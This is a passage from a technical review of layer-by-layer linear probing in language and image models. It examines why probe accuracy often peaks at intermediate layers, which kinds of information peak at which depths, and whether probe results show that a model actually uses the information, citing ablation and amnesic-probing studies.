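The mutual information stays at 1 bit because x₁ and x₂ remain in the first two coordinates and always determine y. The information a logistic regression can use rises from 0 bits to almost 1, then falls to about 0.49 when the product is ±0.2.

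Shrinking alone wouldn't lower accuracy, since a probe can compensate with a larger weight. Accuracy can fall when the feature becomes small relative to the variation around it. Later layers can cause this without changing the product, by writing larger features in the same direction, and noise from damaged weights could cause it too. Accuracy then falls only if the probe can't remove the interference. If the unrelated variation also appeared by itself in another coordinate, the probe could subtract it and recover the product exactly.

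Leung's negation task is a real version of this example, with the adjective as x₁ and the presence of "not" as x₂.

### Information from other tokens

The data processing inequality covers the hidden states of all tokens together, whereas many probes read only one token. A single token's hidden state can gain information in the ordinary sense, because attention brings it in from elsewhere. In the standard form, which Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, set out in their appendix, attention computes three vectors from each token's hidden state: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token t is a weighted sum of values:

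$$o_t = \sum_{s \leq t} a_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{u \leq t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d}}}$$

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights add up to 1.

In "The plot was dull.", the full stop's hidden state starts as only its own embedding. If a layer gives "dull" an attention weight of 0.5 at the full stop, the value vector for "dull", scaled by 0.5, goes into the attention output, which the layer adds to the full stop's hidden state. That hidden state now contains information about the sentiment that it lacked one layer earlier. The other tokens' hidden states already contained this information, so the total across all tokens hasn't grown.

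Accuracy at the last token therefore rises both because information arrives at that token and because layers turn it into a form that a linear probe can read. Averaging the hidden states of all tokens removes much of the first effect, since the average includes every word from layer 0 on. If accuracy still rises with depth, the layers must be combining or re-coding the words.

A single token's hidden state can also lose information. Later layers might overwrite the sentiment at the full stop while a probe can still read it at "dull". So a fall in probe accuracy at the last token doesn't show that the whole model has lost the feature.

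### How large is the late fall?

Skean and colleagues made the best-known comparison of intermediate and final layers. They used each layer's output as an embedding (one vector per text) in 32 English-language tasks from MTEB, a standard benchmark. They tested Pythia and Llama 3, which predict each token from the ones before it; BERT, which is trained to fill in masked words using the text on both sides; Mamba, which replaces attention with a running state; and LLM2Vec, a family of language models retrained to produce embeddings. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

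Only ten of the 32 tasks behind those figures were ordinary classification, so the figures don't describe probe curves alone. The other tasks included grouping texts by topic, ranking search results and scoring how similar two sentences are. Many of these use distances between embeddings without training a classifier. Distances depend on everything in the vector, so unrelated features that a trained probe would learn to ignore can lower the score.

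The fall is smaller in newer models tested only on classification. For *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions on the hidden states of nine language models, averaged over all tokens, for 24 tasks in 31 languages. They also probed the intermediate results inside each layer, including the normalized copy of the residual stream that the feed-forward part takes as input. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

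| Model | Residual stream, final layer | Residual stream, 60% of depth | Normalized copy, 60% of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
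| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 |

In the residual stream, moving the probe from the final layer to 60% of depth gained at most about 1.4 points, and in the smallest Llama it lost 1.1. A late fall this small is easy to miss without the checks described in the previous section. These figures are averages over many tasks, and accuracy on individual labels can fall further, as in Marín's experiment on right and wrong answers.

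The last column shows how strongly the score depends on the form of the information. Normalization adds no information, yet the normalized copy scored 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than the residual stream at the same depth in all nine models. Part of this advantage may come from normalized hidden states being easier to fit under the training conditions. Each logistic regression had only 8 to 16 training examples per label and at most 100 training steps, and the procedure that Odonnat and colleagues describe for language models doesn't standardize the coordinates first.

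The fall doesn't always last to the end of the network, and any explanation of it has to allow for that. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), which also uses MTEB, reports that in most task types scores improve up to the middle layers, get worse, and then recover near the top. The best layer was usually among the last few, though not always the very last.

### Specialization for next-token prediction

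The most common explanation is that the last layers prepare the model's output. Attention in each layer reads the hidden states from the layer below, so the final layer's hidden states are used only to predict the next token. After "She moved to New", that means distinguishing "York" from "Zealand", and the sentiment of the paragraph matters much less. If the last layers write large features that distinguish candidate tokens, these could act like the unrelated variation in the constructed example.

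The model's output step supports part of this argument. Saurez and colleagues point out that because this step is linear, any feature it uses must lie along fixed directions that don't depend on the context. The final layer therefore has to keep those features linearly readable, but it doesn't have to do so for features the output step ignores.

Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become "overly specialized to the pretraining objective", but they didn't test this directly. Their best evidence is a comparison of image models, using probe accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next token. In four models that don't predict images piece by piece, accuracy kept rising to the final layers. They conclude that sequential prediction is the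 main cause of the peak in the middle.

Two findings count against that conclusion. BERT doesn't predict text from left to right, yet its intermediate layers beat its final one in Skean and colleagues' own results. Odonnat and colleagues also found intermediate peaks in image models that don't predict sequentially, provided the pictures were unlike those used in training. On Quickdraw, a collection of line drawings, intermediate layers clearly beat the final layer in all four model families they tested. Specialization could still contribute to the peaks in these models, since each was trained for some objective, but it can't be specific to next-token prediction.

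### Compression

A second explanation is that later layers squeeze the hidden states into fewer directions and lose features that the training objective doesn't need. Skean and colleagues measured this with an entropy. They took the hidden states of all tokens in a text, computed how much they vary along each independent direction, and divided by the total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. In the version they mostly use, the entropy is:

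$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Raising e to the power S gives an effective number of directions. If four directions have equal shares of 0.25, the result is 4. If one has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the result is about 1.2. Skean and colleagues call S prompt entropy when they compute it from the tokens of one text, and dataset entropy when they compute it from the average hidden states of many texts.

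In Pythia, prompt entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers. The dip was deeper in larger models and grew during training. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's.

Pythia's hidden states were most compressed around the middle layers, where task performance tended to be best. This doesn't fit the idea that accuracy falls in later layers because compression destroys useful features. Skean and colleagues instead suggest that compression helps the middle layers by removing noise. An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), reports a similar relationship in Llama 3 8B. Lower entropy in the intermediate layers, meaning more compression, went with better performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (correlation −0.43).

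The evidence for a benefit is also weak. Skean and colleagues report strong correlations between their measures and task scores, but they computed these across the layers of single models. Neighbouring layers resemble each other and many quantities change smoothly with depth, so almost any two such quantities will correlate. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* finds no benefit. Scores on tasks about meaning didn't improve in the middle layers, where information about the exact words was hardest to recover.

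### The tunnel effect

Compression and a late fall occur together in image classifiers. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained three types of network on small photographs and probed every layer. Categories became linearly readable over the early layers, and then probe accuracy stayed almost flat. They call this second part of the network the tunnel, and define its start as the first layer where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories, the tunnel began at layer 7 of 19 in a VGG network and layer 20 of 34 in a ResNet.

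Inside the tunnel, the representations kept changing even though accuracy on the trained categories didn't. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions along which the representations varied more than a thousandth as much as they did along the largest direction. In the simpler networks, this number fell to roughly ten, one per category. Pictures in the same category moved closer together, and the categories moved further apart.

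When they trained new probes on the CIFAR-10 networks to recognize ten categories from another dataset, CIFAR-100, accuracy rose up to the start of the tunnel and then dropped, closely following the number of directions. In most experiments, the best layer was the last one before the tunnel. The same network can therefore show accuracy that levels off for the labels it was trained on but rises and then falls for other labels. Konz and colleagues' curves for snakes and textures showed a similar contrast.

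Language models may not have tunnels of this kind. A classifier with ten categories can discard nearly everything about a picture except its category, whereas a language model has to choose among more than 100,000 tokens and needs many more directions. Masarczyk and colleagues also measured variation across pictures, while prompt entropy measures variation across the tokens of one text, so the two kinds of compression needn't occur in the same layers.

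### Distribution shift

A third explanation is that deeper layers are more closely fitted to the model's training data, so they work less well on unfamiliar inputs. Odonnat and colleagues tested this on 15 image models. They trained probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and tested them on pictures degraded by blur, snow, loss of contrast or two types of noise, each at three levels of severity. As the degradation became more severe, the best probing location moved earlier and its advantage over the final layer grew.

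Only the test pictures changed in this experiment, so it shows that degrading the inputs moves the peak, but not exactly why. The degraded pictures differed from those used to train the models and from those used to train the probes. Deeper layers might represent such pictures poorly, or probes trained on clean pictures might work less well on degraded ones at those layers.

Odonnat and colleagues also compared 18 datasets and found that the harder a dataset was to probe at the final layer, the more probing at a better location helped, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because accuracy can improve much more on a dataset with 40% errors than on a dataset of flowers where most models already score above 99%. They describe their findings as "observational, not causal", because the models and datasets differ in many ways at once. A closely related study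 of image models, *Layer by layer, module by module*, goes further and calls distribution shift the "primary cause" of the decline in deeper layers.

None of this work varied the shift in a language model. If language models behave the same way, unusual text could move a peak to shallower layers even in an undamaged model. Comparisons between a suspect model and its reference should therefore include some ordinary text.

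### Which causes have researchers tested by intervention?

The strongest tests change one thing about a network or its training and then measure the curve again. When Masarczyk and colleagues made a simple network deeper, the tunnel still began at the fourth layer, and all the extra layers became part of it. When they trained a ResNet on CINIC-10, another set of small photographs, the tunnel began at layer 17 with all ten categories and at layer 9 with only three. Fewer training categories also made accuracy on other labels fall earlier. The training task therefore helps determine where the fall begins, at least in image classifiers. The evidence that losing directions causes the fall is still correlational, because nobody in these experiments changed the number of directions alone.

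Spiridonov and colleagues came closer to isolating compression. They measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a layer's input from its output in convolutional networks, which are image models with layers of varying width. They then gave a layer random weights that matched the trained ones in a single property, such as how unevenly the layer amplifies different directions of its input. Matching this unevenness tended to make the input harder to reconstruct, as one would expect if weakened directions become hard to read. But reconstructing a layer's input differs from predicting a label, and the experiment didn't test whether the late fall in accuracy changed.

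The most direct test of specialization and distribution shift as explanations is a fine-tuning experiment by Odonnat and colleagues. They took a vision transformer trained on a large collection of labelled photographs and probed it on four datasets. On those furthest from its training data, accuracy peaked at intermediate layers. After they fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset, accuracy rose all the way to the final layers.

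So further training can remove the late fall. But the experiment can't separate the two explanations, because fine-tuning both made the pictures familiar and made the probed label the network's training target. Training on the same pictures with a different target would help to tell the explanations apart.

Language models offer only indirect evidence. LLM2Vec adds training that rewards useful text embeddings and lets tokens attend in both directions. This training might be expected to remove the late fall if next-token prediction were its whole cause, but *Does Representation Matter?* found that the best intermediate layer of an LLM2Vec model still beat the final one by at least 2%. The additional training may have been too short to reshape the final layers. A fairer test would be to train two language models from scratch on the same text with different objectives and compare their probe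 curves.

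## Which kinds of information peak at which depths in intact models?

In intact models, a word's dictionary form is normally easiest to read in the first few layers. On a question that takes several steps of reasoning, probe accuracy is normally low in the shallow layers and peaks halfway through the network or later. A peak at layer 3 can therefore point to damage on the reasoning question, where intact models normally peak deeper, but not on the dictionary form.

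### The order of tasks in BERT

Traditional language software first labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, then worked out the sentence's grammar, and then its meaning. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used eight labelling tasks to test whether information about these stages appears in the same order across the 24 layers of BERT-large. The probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

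They didn't plot a separate probe for each layer, because the information about a word may be spread over several layers. One of their two measures gives the probe a weighted sum of the hidden states from all layers and lets it learn the weights. A task whose weights are concentrated on deep layers counts as a deep task. The other measure trains a series of probes, where probe l can use layers 0 to l, and records how much each extra layer improves the score:

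$$\Delta^{(l)} = \text{Score}^{(l)} - \text{Score}^{(l-1)}, \qquad \text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{l \geq 1} l\,\Delta^{(l)}}{\sum_{l \geq 1} \Delta^{(l)}}$$

In a hypothetical example, layer 1 adds 8 points, layer 2 adds 2, layer 10 adds 2, and the other layers add nothing. The expected layer is (8 + 4 + 20) / 12, or about 2.7, even though layer 10 adds 2 points.

On both measures, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The 12-layer BERT-base had the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth as in BERT-large.

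The order in which different kinds of information peak is better supported than any particular depth. For many tasks, the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute this gap to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow cues. For instance, 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0. Some tasks had no clear location. When the task was to identify the relation between two things, such as cause and effect, the weights were almost equal across all layers.

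The order also holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the shallow probes labelled Toronto as a place. The label changed to an organization (the sports team) only after the probes had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked".

These results don't directly show where a probe curve would peak. A probe that can use all layers up to l still has the information from shallower layers, so its score rarely falls as l increases. BERT also uses the text on both sides of a word. Models like GPT and Llama use only the text up to that word, so an experimenter would have to probe a later token than "toronto".

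### Words, word forms and grammar

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed each layer of 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The probes predicted a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for both "walk" and "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The words came from sentences in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish.

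Linear probes identified a word's lemma best in layers 0 to 2, mostly with 80% to 100% accuracy, and less accurately in deeper layers. Accuracy dropped from about 90% to 30% in DeBERTa-v3-Large, a relative of BERT, but much less in Pythia-6.9B. In Turkish it dropped from 95% to 25%, and in Russian only to 60–80%. For inflection, accuracy stayed between 90% and 100% at every depth in most languages, and between 85% and 92% in Turkish.

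Accuracy for the lemma peaks early because, at layer 0, the probe only has to learn that a few embeddings belong to the same dictionary entry. (If a word spans several tokens, the probe uses the last one.) Later layers add information about the context, and the word itself becomes harder to read. Small neural networks lost less accuracy with depth than linear probes did, so Li and Subramani conclude that deeper layers still hold the lemma, but increasingly in a nonlinear form.

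Their results extend only the early part of BERT's order to newer models, because lemma and inflection are properties of single words and most of the tasks in the BERT study concern relations between words.

Whether a sentence is grammatical depends on relations between its words. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is wrong only because "are" should agree with "key". In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences and corrupted a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few words. They trained probes on the last token to separate the originals from the corrupted copies in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes generally did best in the middle layers, but the peak wasn't sharp. Probes on small random samples of coordinates from all layers also worked, which suggests that most layers carry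 part of the signal.

### Facts, emotions and reasoning

*Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) has the broadest comparison of labels in intact models. It covers nine models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen families and nine datasets about facts, emotions and reasoning. The probes are logistic regressions trained on the normalized copy of the residual stream that goes into each feed-forward part, which Odonnat and colleagues found slightly easier to read than the residual stream itself. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the datasets in Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers.

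| What the probe predicts | Layer 1 | 25% of depth | 50% | 67% | 83% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a city is in the named country (Cities) | 48.1 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Whether a film review is positive (STSA) | 69.7 | 93.0 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 |
| Whether a tweet is hate speech (HateEval) | 71.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 83.5 |
| Whether a more varied factual claim is true (Counterfact) | 48.6 | 76.3 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 76.8 | 76.0 |
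| The answer to a yes/no question that takes several steps (StrategyQA) | 56.7 | 67.6 | 76.3 | 71.6 | 71.0 | 69.3 |
| Whether a coin is still heads up after several possible flips (Coinflip) | 47.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 | 79.5 | 70.0 | 64.5 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers. In this model, however, all six curves are highest at half depth, though Cities has the same score at 67% depth. The labels differ in how steeply accuracy rises before half depth and falls after it. At a quarter of the depth, the film-review probe is within a point of its best score, while the coin probe is almost 30 points below its own. By the last layer, the film-review probe has dropped 0.4 points from its peak and the coin probe has dropped 18.

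The coin task is hard for the same reason as the product of x₁ and x₂ in the constructed example. The answer depends on whether the number of flips is even, so no single flip decides it. Only 100 of the dataset's 500 questions are held out for testing, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points. The difference between 82.5% and 79.5% could be noise, but the later fall is too large to be noise.

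A small change could move the film-review peak, because its accuracy curve is nearly flat from a quarter of the depth onwards. Moving the coin task's peak to the shallow layers would take a much larger change.

Accuracy on the harder tasks doesn't peak at the same depth in every model. In Gemma 7B, accuracy was highest at 67% of the model's depth, out of six depths measured, for both the coin task (88.0%) and the multi-step questions (73.3%).

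The claim about complexity is partly circular, because Jin and colleagues called a dataset easy if probes already did well on it at shallow or middle depths. Their independent measure of difficulty, the average accuracy of three chat models asked the questions directly, only partly agrees with the probe curves. The chat models scored lowest on the coin task, at 59.2%, as expected. But they got only 66.0% on sarcastic headlines, less than on the multi-step questions, while probes on Llama 2 13B reached 93.6% on the headlines by half depth.

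Accuracy alone can suggest the wrong depth. On CommonClaim, a set of everyday claims labelled by people, accuracy in Llama 2 13B was about 74% from layer 1 to the end. Jin and colleagues therefore count it among the tasks that models already understand in the shallow layers. But the F1 score, which is near 0 when a probe almost never finds the rarer class, was 0.03 at layer 1 and 0.52 at half depth. The layer 1 probe must have given nearly every claim the more common label. AUROC also rose, from 0.62 to 0.75, so the signal grew with depth even though accuracy didn't.

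The other result is a misleading dip in accuracy. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy on film reviews was 51.3% at a quarter of the depth, which looks like chance, but AUROC was 0.913. The probe ranked the reviews well, but its threshold was so far off that it classified almost all of them as positive.

### How fine an order do the data support?

In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens ranked 16 categories of task, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, by the layer where each became readable in four instruction-tuned models. Some categories, including logical reasoning, became readable earlier than others in all four. This doesn't conflict with the late rise on the coin task, because the labels differ. A probe may classify a problem as logical reasoning from its wording long before the model starts to solve it.

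The exact ranking of the categories depended heavily on how the hidden states were scaled. Bouwens standardized them by default. When he left them unscaled, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.287 with the original. When he scaled each hidden state to the same length, the correlation was 0.101. Part of this difference is probably noise, because there were only 215 prompts, or about 13 per category. Bouwens therefore compares only early, middle and late phases, and most rankings of labels by depth are best read at that level of detail.

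### Information that has to come from other tokens

Some curves rise at a particular layer because information from the rest of the text reaches the probed token there. *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studied signals about language in six multilingual models, using English, Spanish, Chinese, French and German. Average accuracy rose by 73.5 to 80.7 points from layer 0 to layer 1. In five of the six models, neural-network probes did no better than linear ones, with an average difference of at most half a point.

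A rise that large means accuracy at layer 0 was at most 26.5%, when guessing among five languages would give 20%. This is surprisingly low, because the words of a sentence usually identify its language. The probes may have read a single token that the languages share, such as a full stop, whose embedding doesn't indicate the language. Whatever the cause, a curve that is already high at layer 1 is normal for this kind of label.

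Information from thousands of tokens earlier can arrive in much later layers. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, hid a sentence containing a "magic number" in about 16,000 tokens of filler text, then asked for the number at the end of the text. Probes on the last token had to pick it from eight candidates, so chance was 12.5%. The researchers had trained seven small models with 18 layers each. One used full attention throughout, so every token could attend to all earlier ones. The other six alternated full attention with a more efficient kind of layer. In three of them, the efficient layers could attend only to the last 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, and in the other three, they kept a running summary of the text.

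Accuracy typically peaked at intermediate layers and then declined. In one model, it stayed below 20% for the first nine layers, rose to 47.7% at the tenth and 95.3% at the eleventh, and had fallen to 74.9% by the last layer.

In the six mixed models, accuracy rose almost only at the full-attention layers in the middle of the network. The layers between them, which use less compute, added little and sometimes lowered it. A model's design determines which layers can retrieve distant information, and so limits where accuracy can rise. Two mixed models of equal depth could have different retrieval peaks just because their full-attention layers are in different places.

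### The same label in different models

Size alone doesn't predict peak depth. Jin and colleagues report that larger models in a family reach higher peak accuracy and usually level off earlier. At a quarter of the depth, for example, accuracy on varied factual claims was 68.4% in Llama 2 7B and 76.3% in Llama 2 13B. On the coin task, however, the smaller model was more accurate, at 61.5% compared with 53.0%. Their "converging point" is also hard to interpret. The printed formula selects the deepest layer where accuracy changes by less than 3%, which would usually be near the end of the network. They report many early converging points, so they presumably calculated something else.

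Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found more variation between models in *Detection Without Correction*. They gave seven models 500 trivia questions and probed the last token of the prompt to predict whether the answer would be correct.

| Model | Layers | Best depth | AUROC at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 9% | 0.619 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 45% | 0.481 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0% | 0.631 |
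| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 47% | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 59% | 0.658 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 25% | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85% | 0.630 |

The two largest models, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, have almost the same number of parameters, but their best layers are at 25% and 85% of depth, respectively. Roy and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning accounts for Qwen's late peak, but acknowledge that the models also differ in architecture and training data. They call Pythia-6.9B anomalous because its best layer is much shallower than Pythia-1.4B's. Someone who used Pythia-6.9B as the reference for a possibly damaged Qwen2.5-7B would miss a shift in Qwen's best layer from 85% to 25%.

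All seven curves are weak, however. Pythia-160M scored below chance, so its best depth is uninformative. Pythia-410M answered 105 of the 500 questions correctly, so an AUROC of 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.03. The wide range of depths may therefore reflect noise as well as real differences between the models.

The peak at 0% in Pythia-410M is the strangest result. Roy and colleagues describe this as the embedding layer and say the peak could be a real finding or an error in extracting the hidden states. There is good reason to suspect an error, because Pythia's embeddings contain no information about position. If every prompt ended with the same token, the AUROC at layer 0 would have to be 0.5, so either the prompts ended in different tokens or the vectors weren't plain embeddings.

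The layer numbering may explain the peak at "layer 0". Depths of 9% and 45% in 12-layer models match layers 1 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 11. A 12-layer model has 13 hidden states, counting the embedding, so this scale omits one. If the embedding is the one omitted, "layer 0" is the output of the first transformer layer, where attention has already brought in information from the question. A peak there would be possible, though still very shallow.

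### Intact models without a signal

Some intact models may have no peak. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to predict where a model's next-token predictions are worse than its confidence suggests. Confidence is the probability the model gives its most likely next token. He measured the rank correlation between the probe's score and the model's error, controlling for confidence and the hidden state's norm. These controls reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289 in GPT-2 Small, and by an average of 60% across 14 models.

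Almost no signal remained in three versions of Pythia with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, one with 410 million parameters and two with 1.4 billion. Their correlations were about 0.10, and Carmichael treats anything up to 0.15 as undetectable. Six other Pythia configurations had correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. In the Llama family, the signal remained in the 1B model but not in any measured layer of the 3B or 8B model.

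The missing signal isn't evidence of damage, because Pythia-1.4B had it early in training and lost it while the model's predictions continued to improve. Carmichael attributes the loss to the architecture, but the effect also depends on training. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and attention heads and the same hidden state size, yet their results differ.

Pythia-1.4B also had the highest AUROC in Roy and colleagues' table. The two findings are compatible, because Roy and colleagues didn't remove the influence of confidence from their probes. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its answer predicted correctness better than the best probe did, so their probes may have been detecting confidence too. Two probe curves that seem to concern errors can therefore reflect different signals.

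### Which early peaks are normal?

The table combines these results with those from earlier sections. Depths are relative unless given as layer numbers. The last column shows whether a shallow peak, or a curve that nearly reaches its maximum in the shallow layers, is normal for the label.

| Property | Usual depth | Models | Source | Is an early peak normal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary form of a word | Layers 0–2, then a fall | 25 models | Li and Subramani | **Yes** |
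| Inflection of a word | Level from layer 0 | 25 models | Li and Subramani | **Yes**, at any depth |
| Signals about the language of a text | Large jump at layer 1 | Six multilingual models | Kim and Lee | **Yes** |
| Whether a question concerns events after training | Level after a few layers | Qwen3-1.7B | Kazei | **Yes** |
| Parts of speech | Earliest of the tasks compared | BERT | Tenney and colleagues | **Yes** |
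| Emotion | 0–0.13 in one study, 0.39 in another | Llama 3.1 8B; Llama 3.2 3B | Di Palma and colleagues; Bollepally and colleagues | **Depends on the set-up** |
| Film-review sentiment, hate speech, locations of cities | Near the maximum by 0.25, then almost level | Llama 2 13B | Jin and colleagues | **Yes**, from about 0.25 |
| Right or wrong answer in the prompt | 0.21–0.52 | Six models | Marín | Only in some models |
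| Grammaticality of a sentence | Middle layers, broad | Six models | Wang and colleagues | No |
| Number hidden in a long text | Middle layers | Seven 18-layer models | Qiao and colleagues | No |
| Multi-step questions and coin flips | 0.50–0.67 | Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B | Jin and colleagues | No |
| Truth of a statement | 0.64–0.80 | Seven sizes of Qwen2.5 | *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* | No |
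| Whether the model will refuse or answer wrongly | Last layers | Qwen3-1.7B | Kazei | No |
| Whether the coming answer will be correct | 0–0.85, on weak curves | Seven models | Roy and colleagues | Unclear |

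## Does the peak layer show where the model computes or uses the information?

The peak layer shows where a linear probe reads the information best, but not which layer computed it or whether the model uses it from there. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) found a wide gap between reading and use in an intact model. They had Llama-3.3-70B write both sides of 28 conversations about planning a research project. The speakers ranged from a school student to a professor but never stated their credentials.

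Okamoto and Sarti probed for the partner's level of expertise just before the model's next turn. The probe's accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 of 80, compared with 25% for guessing, and was near chance by layer 40. They then altered the hidden state as if the partner had a different level of expertise. The change had an effect of 0.01 on the last layer when made at layer 8 and 0.86 when made at layer 36, where 1 is a full effect.

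### Four claims about a layer

Discussions of probe curves often run together four claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The information is present at the layer | Any classifier, however flexible, predicts the label from the hidden states better than chance |
| It is linearly readable there | A linear probe does so on held-out examples |
| The layer computed it | The information is missing just before one of the layer's operations and available just after it, and blocking that operation removes it |
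| The model uses it from there | Changing the information at that layer changes the output, and equally large unrelated changes don't |

A probe curve is direct evidence only of how well a linear probe can read the information at each layer. A successful probe also proves that the layer contains the information, but a failed one doesn't prove that the information is absent.

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Ye, Wong and colleagues probed Gemma-2-9B while it worked through bracket sequences step by step (*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026). The probes recovered the number of open brackets with 82.0% accuracy, but the model got none of the final answers right. The written steps may have stated that number, in which case the probes could have picked it up from the text.

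A model can also use information in layers where probes read it only weakly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the hidden states of image patches that show an object altered the model's count, although probes could read the count from those states only weakly. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the same patches, but changing their hidden states did not affect the output.

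### Deleting the probe's direction

A common test of use is to delete the direction that the probe found. The probe's weight vector w points in the direction along which its score rises. With ŵ for the same vector scaled to length 1, direction ablation subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

If the hidden state h is (3, 4) and the probe's unit weight vector ŵ is (1, 0), removing the component of h along ŵ leaves (0, 4). After the experimenter does this for every example, the original probe gives them all the same score. The experimenter then runs the remaining layers on the altered hidden states and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

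Deleting any direction could do some harm, so the experimenter repeats the test with random directions. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) added a stricter control, using random directions along which the hidden states vary about as much as along the probe's direction. Deleting these removed at most 0.4% of the models' accuracy above chance. So where deleting the probe's direction did damage, the amount of variation removed doesn't explain the damage.

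Because the ablation leaves the information in place, Jiang rejects two inferences that researchers often make. The first is that a large loss is evidence that the model needs the information, and the second is that a loss near zero is evidence that it doesn't.

### Refitting the probe

As a check, Jiang trains a new probe on the ablated hidden states. In a four-layer transformer trained to track how many brackets are open, the original probe scored 1.000 before the ablation, and the new probe also scored 1.000 after it. In 58 of 60 small trained models, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original score.

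For example, suppose a hidden state has two coordinates that both store the label y, as (y, y), and the probe uses only the first. Ablating that coordinate leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still recover y perfectly from the second. If later layers use only the first coordinate, the model fails even though the hidden state still contains y. If they use only the second, the ablation doesn't affect the model, even though the model depends entirely on y.

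A loss well above that from random directions is still evidence that the model relies on that particular direction. But neither this result nor a loss near zero shows whether the model needs the information at that layer.

A better test of whether the model needs the information is to delete directions from the hidden states until no linear probe can recover it better than chance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT's final hidden states and measured how well the model then predicted words. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information took 585 directions and lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing 585 random directions lowered it only to 56.5%. A probe could also tell whether a word began a phrase, with 85.1% accuracy compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer, but removing that information slightly improved word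 prediction.

Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how important the property was to the model, though six is a small sample. One of the six results is also hard to interpret, because removing information about the grammatical links between words meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting that many random directions did nearly as much damage.

Jiang used the same procedure on two other tasks. In parity, the model tracks whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even. In the permutation task, it tracks the order of three items after a series of rearrangements. Deleting one direction cost small models between 0 and 4.9% of their above-chance accuracy. Deleting all the directions found by repeated probing cost 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while the same number of random directions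 cost at most 3.9%. (An appendix lists single-direction losses of 19% and 32% for two of the parity models, so the exact size of the contrast is unclear.)

A small attention-free Mamba model trained on parity was an exception to this pattern. After Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe scored 51.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, but the model still solved the task. It evidently didn't rely on parity being linearly readable at that layer.

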